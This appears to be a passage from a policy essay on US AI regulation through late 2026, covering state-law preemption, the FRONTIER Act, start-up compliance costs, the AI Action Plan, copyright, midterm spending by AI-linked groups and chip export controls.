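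Colorado is a better example for the administration. The state's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination covered decisions such as hiring, so it affected many businesses that don't train models. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The change probably saved both small and large businesses money and took some protection away from job applicants whom an AI system wrongly rejects.

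By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. In July, the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency had no such authority. Connecticut's governor had signed a broad AI law despite the technology industry's request for a veto.

The leading bill in Congress was the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their first draft, in June, would override state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposed such a freeze. At a debate, Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's bill, said, "Three years is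 a lifetime in AI," according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

The version of the bill introduced in July covered developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, which would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, but that Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take control in January.

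The choice between these versions mostly affects large developers. Under the July text, they could have asked a court to strike down Illinois's yearly audit, whereas under a floor they would have to follow whichever audit rule was stricter. Small developers don't have to do that audit either way. But if the federal bill keeps a computing threshold but not the states' revenue test, a start-up that trains a very large model before it has many customers could face heavier duties under federal law than under state law.

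### One national standard or fifty state laws

Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, said in the same debate that inconsistent requirements could cost smaller businesses the most, and that some might stop serving the states where compliance is hardest. His reasoning is sound for a company subject to every state's law.

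Suppose a start-up that sells hiring software has $10 million in revenue. Complying with the first state's law costs it $100,000, and each further state with different rules adds $20,000. If all fifty states differ, it pays $1.08 million, or nearly 11 per cent of revenue. One national law with similar duties would cost it $100,000, or 1 per cent. The difference would be negligible for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

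The answer changes if states copy one another. If 46 of them adopt the same text and four differ, the start-up pays $180,000, or 1.8 per cent. A national law could also cost a company more than state laws do. One that sells only in states without AI laws pays nothing today but would have to comply with a national law.

Little data exists to settle which case is closer to reality. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but a count doesn't show how many of those laws apply to the same company or contradict one another. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Under CCIA's assumptions, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the figure doesn't show what a small firm would save. A fair test would compare the legal bills of similar start-ups that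 sell in different numbers of regulated states.

The entry of new apps fell sharply under the GDPR, even though it is a single regulation for the whole European Union. So differences between laws can't be the only burden on small companies. The content of a national standard and its exemptions may matter more to them than whether it is the only standard.

The start-up argument is weak for frontier safety laws. The state laws exempt small developers from most duties, so overriding those laws would mostly save money for companies that already employ lawyers in every state. The argument is much stronger for laws on uses of AI. A bill that replaced only those laws, with an exemption for small firms, would do more for start-ups than the FRONTIER Act.

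### The Action Plan, permits and contracts

*Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2025) described the 28-page plan as a call to slash regulations and deploy AI faster. But the plan also offers help to companies challenging the largest AI developers. Officials noted that getting a lot of computing power often requires a long contract with a very large cloud provider, which many start-ups can't afford. They wanted to develop a market where buyers could get computing power immediately or reserve it in advance, as with commodities. They also promised support for open models, partly because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider. The American Innovators Network, which represents small technology companies, praised the plan in a statement collected by the American Presidency Project.

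A working market for computing would weaken the cloud providers' hold on their customers. But it would depend on those providers offering short contracts, which the plan did not require.

Another part of the plan could help incumbents more than any exemption from safety rules. Officials were to review FTC investigations begun under President Biden to ensure that none would "unduly burden AI innovation". In late 2024, the agency had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses. If officials dropped a case like that, citing the race with China, challengers could lose the remedy that competition law is meant to give them.

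The summary of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* argues that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. One of the three orders Trump signed with the plan, listed on the White House's *AI Action Plan* page, speeds up federal permits for data centres. The energy argument is better than most arguments from the race with China, because AI needs electricity and slow permits rarely make a model safer. Slow permits may still protect people living nearby if officials use the time to check noise, water or pollution.

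A data-centre project can qualify for help under the permit order through its size, for example if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load or its sponsor commits at least $500 million. These thresholds exclude small companies from a benefit, whereas the size thresholds in state safety laws spare them a cost.

Cloud companies and Nvidia gain first from new data centres, because they own the buildings or sell the chips. Leading laboratories also gain. OpenAI, for example, is a partner in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that Trump endorsed. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses Stargate as an example of how the race justifies huge investment, and argues that the race story also enables regulatory capture. But start-ups would benefit too if the new capacity made computing cheaper. If rents fell by a fifth, a start-up that spends $50 million a year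 on rented chips would save $10 million, half the compliance cost in the earlier examples.

Federal contracts have gone mostly to established developers. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is little compared with the cost of training frontier models. The companies may benefit more from gaining staff with security clearances and a government customer they can mention to a cautious bank. The Action Plan would also have agencies buy frontier language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", which a small company might struggle to prove. Agencies would have bought some AI without any talk of a race, so only part of this advantage comes from the race argument.

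### Copyright

OpenAI also asked the government in March 2025 to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted works. It warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not. The request plainly served OpenAI, which authors and publishers were suing, but it might help OpenAI's challengers more.

If licences for enough text, images and code cost $300 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.6 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would owe three times its revenue. Lawsuits also burden small companies more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, a sum that would have bankrupted almost any start-up. Open projects would be worst off, because they give their models away and have no sales from which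 to pay royalties.

OpenAI had already signed licensing deals with several large publishers, so a rule that made everyone buy licences might have protected it from newcomers. Instead, it asked that developers be allowed to train on copyrighted work without licences. Writers and artists would bear the cost, which may be a good reason to refuse the request, but entrenchment is not a good reason to refuse it. Trump's December order said only that a national framework should ensure that "copyrights are respected", and left open whether training without permission meets that standard.

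### Who pays for the campaigns

A main dispute between the AI groups that spent money on the 2026 midterm elections was whether Congress should override state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The two largest groups were Leading the Future, which wants one light federal framework, and Public First, which wants stricter rules.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
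|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each in 2025; Joe Lonsdale; Ron Conway | Dario Amodei, $1 million; other safety advocates; Anthropic, through an associated non-profit |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

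The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and most details of Leading the Future's donors come from *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Both groups have money that is hard to trace. Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to the non-profit associated with Public First could not pay for elections. But such gifts can pay for other work, which can free other donations for campaigns.

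Sledge counted $50.7 million of spending by the two networks in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future helped to defeat him. Because the law largely exempts start-ups, his defeat did little for them directly, but it may have discouraged other politicians from writing similar laws.

The victory had other drawbacks. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and Conway said he would not donate again. Leading the Future's high success rate is also weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. One candidate it backed, Florida's governor-elect Byron Donalds, later supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

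The two sides don't divide neatly into incumbents and challengers. Amodei and Brockman both lead incumbents, while Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups as well as in OpenAI. Their political giving goes far beyond AI groups. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts it at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. An investor with shares in both kinds of company can sincerely argue for lighter rules on behalf of start-ups and still make most of their money from a large one.

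After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. By most counts Democrats will have 56, so a determined minority can block a federal safety law. But the group's donors also want Congress to override state laws, which needs 60 votes too, and if nothing passes, California, New York and Illinois keep theirs.

### Chip export controls

Urgency about the race with China can also support regulation. American export controls restrict which advanced chips Nvidia and its competitors may sell to China, and Amodei defends them as part of his pacing plan. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If American developers had a four-month lead, delaying six months for safety work would put them behind. If the controls lengthened that lead to a year, they could delay six months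 and still be ahead.

Amodei makes a related argument about companies. He thinks a careful developer can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works best if that developer is in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

The weakness in both arguments is that nothing obliges the leader to use its lead to proceed more cautiously. A chip ban alone reduces foreign competition for American developers but still lets them release models as fast as they can. Congress could address this by passing export controls and pacing rules together, so that developers get the protection only if they accept the delay. The controls might also make China less willing to coordinate on safety, which would defeat the other half of Amodei's plan.

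The protection is valuable. Some of the subscribers Moonshot turned away when it ran short of computing power presumably bought an American model instead. American start-ups that build on Chinese open models could lose if those models improved more slowly. But they might also gain, because chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American buyers.

Nvidia's interest in chip sales to China is nearly the opposite of the AI laboratories', because a Chinese developer with plenty of chips is a customer for Nvidia but a stronger rival for OpenAI or Anthropic. Advocates of withholding chips cite the fear of losing to China, but so does Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argues that selling them keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

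Huang's version had more success with the administration. After he had lobbied for months, it agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The chips would be worth about $26 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, but none had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Huang resigned in November during a security scandal. Trump, whose support few challengers have, lobbied the directors, and the board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

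Cloud companies have a different problem, because Chinese developers can rent chips abroad that they aren't allowed to buy. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this, and the proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or providing remote access to them. Overseas cloud providers would lose customers. Some already have to verify where their Nvidia chips are, which is easier for a large provider than a small one. At the start of December the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.
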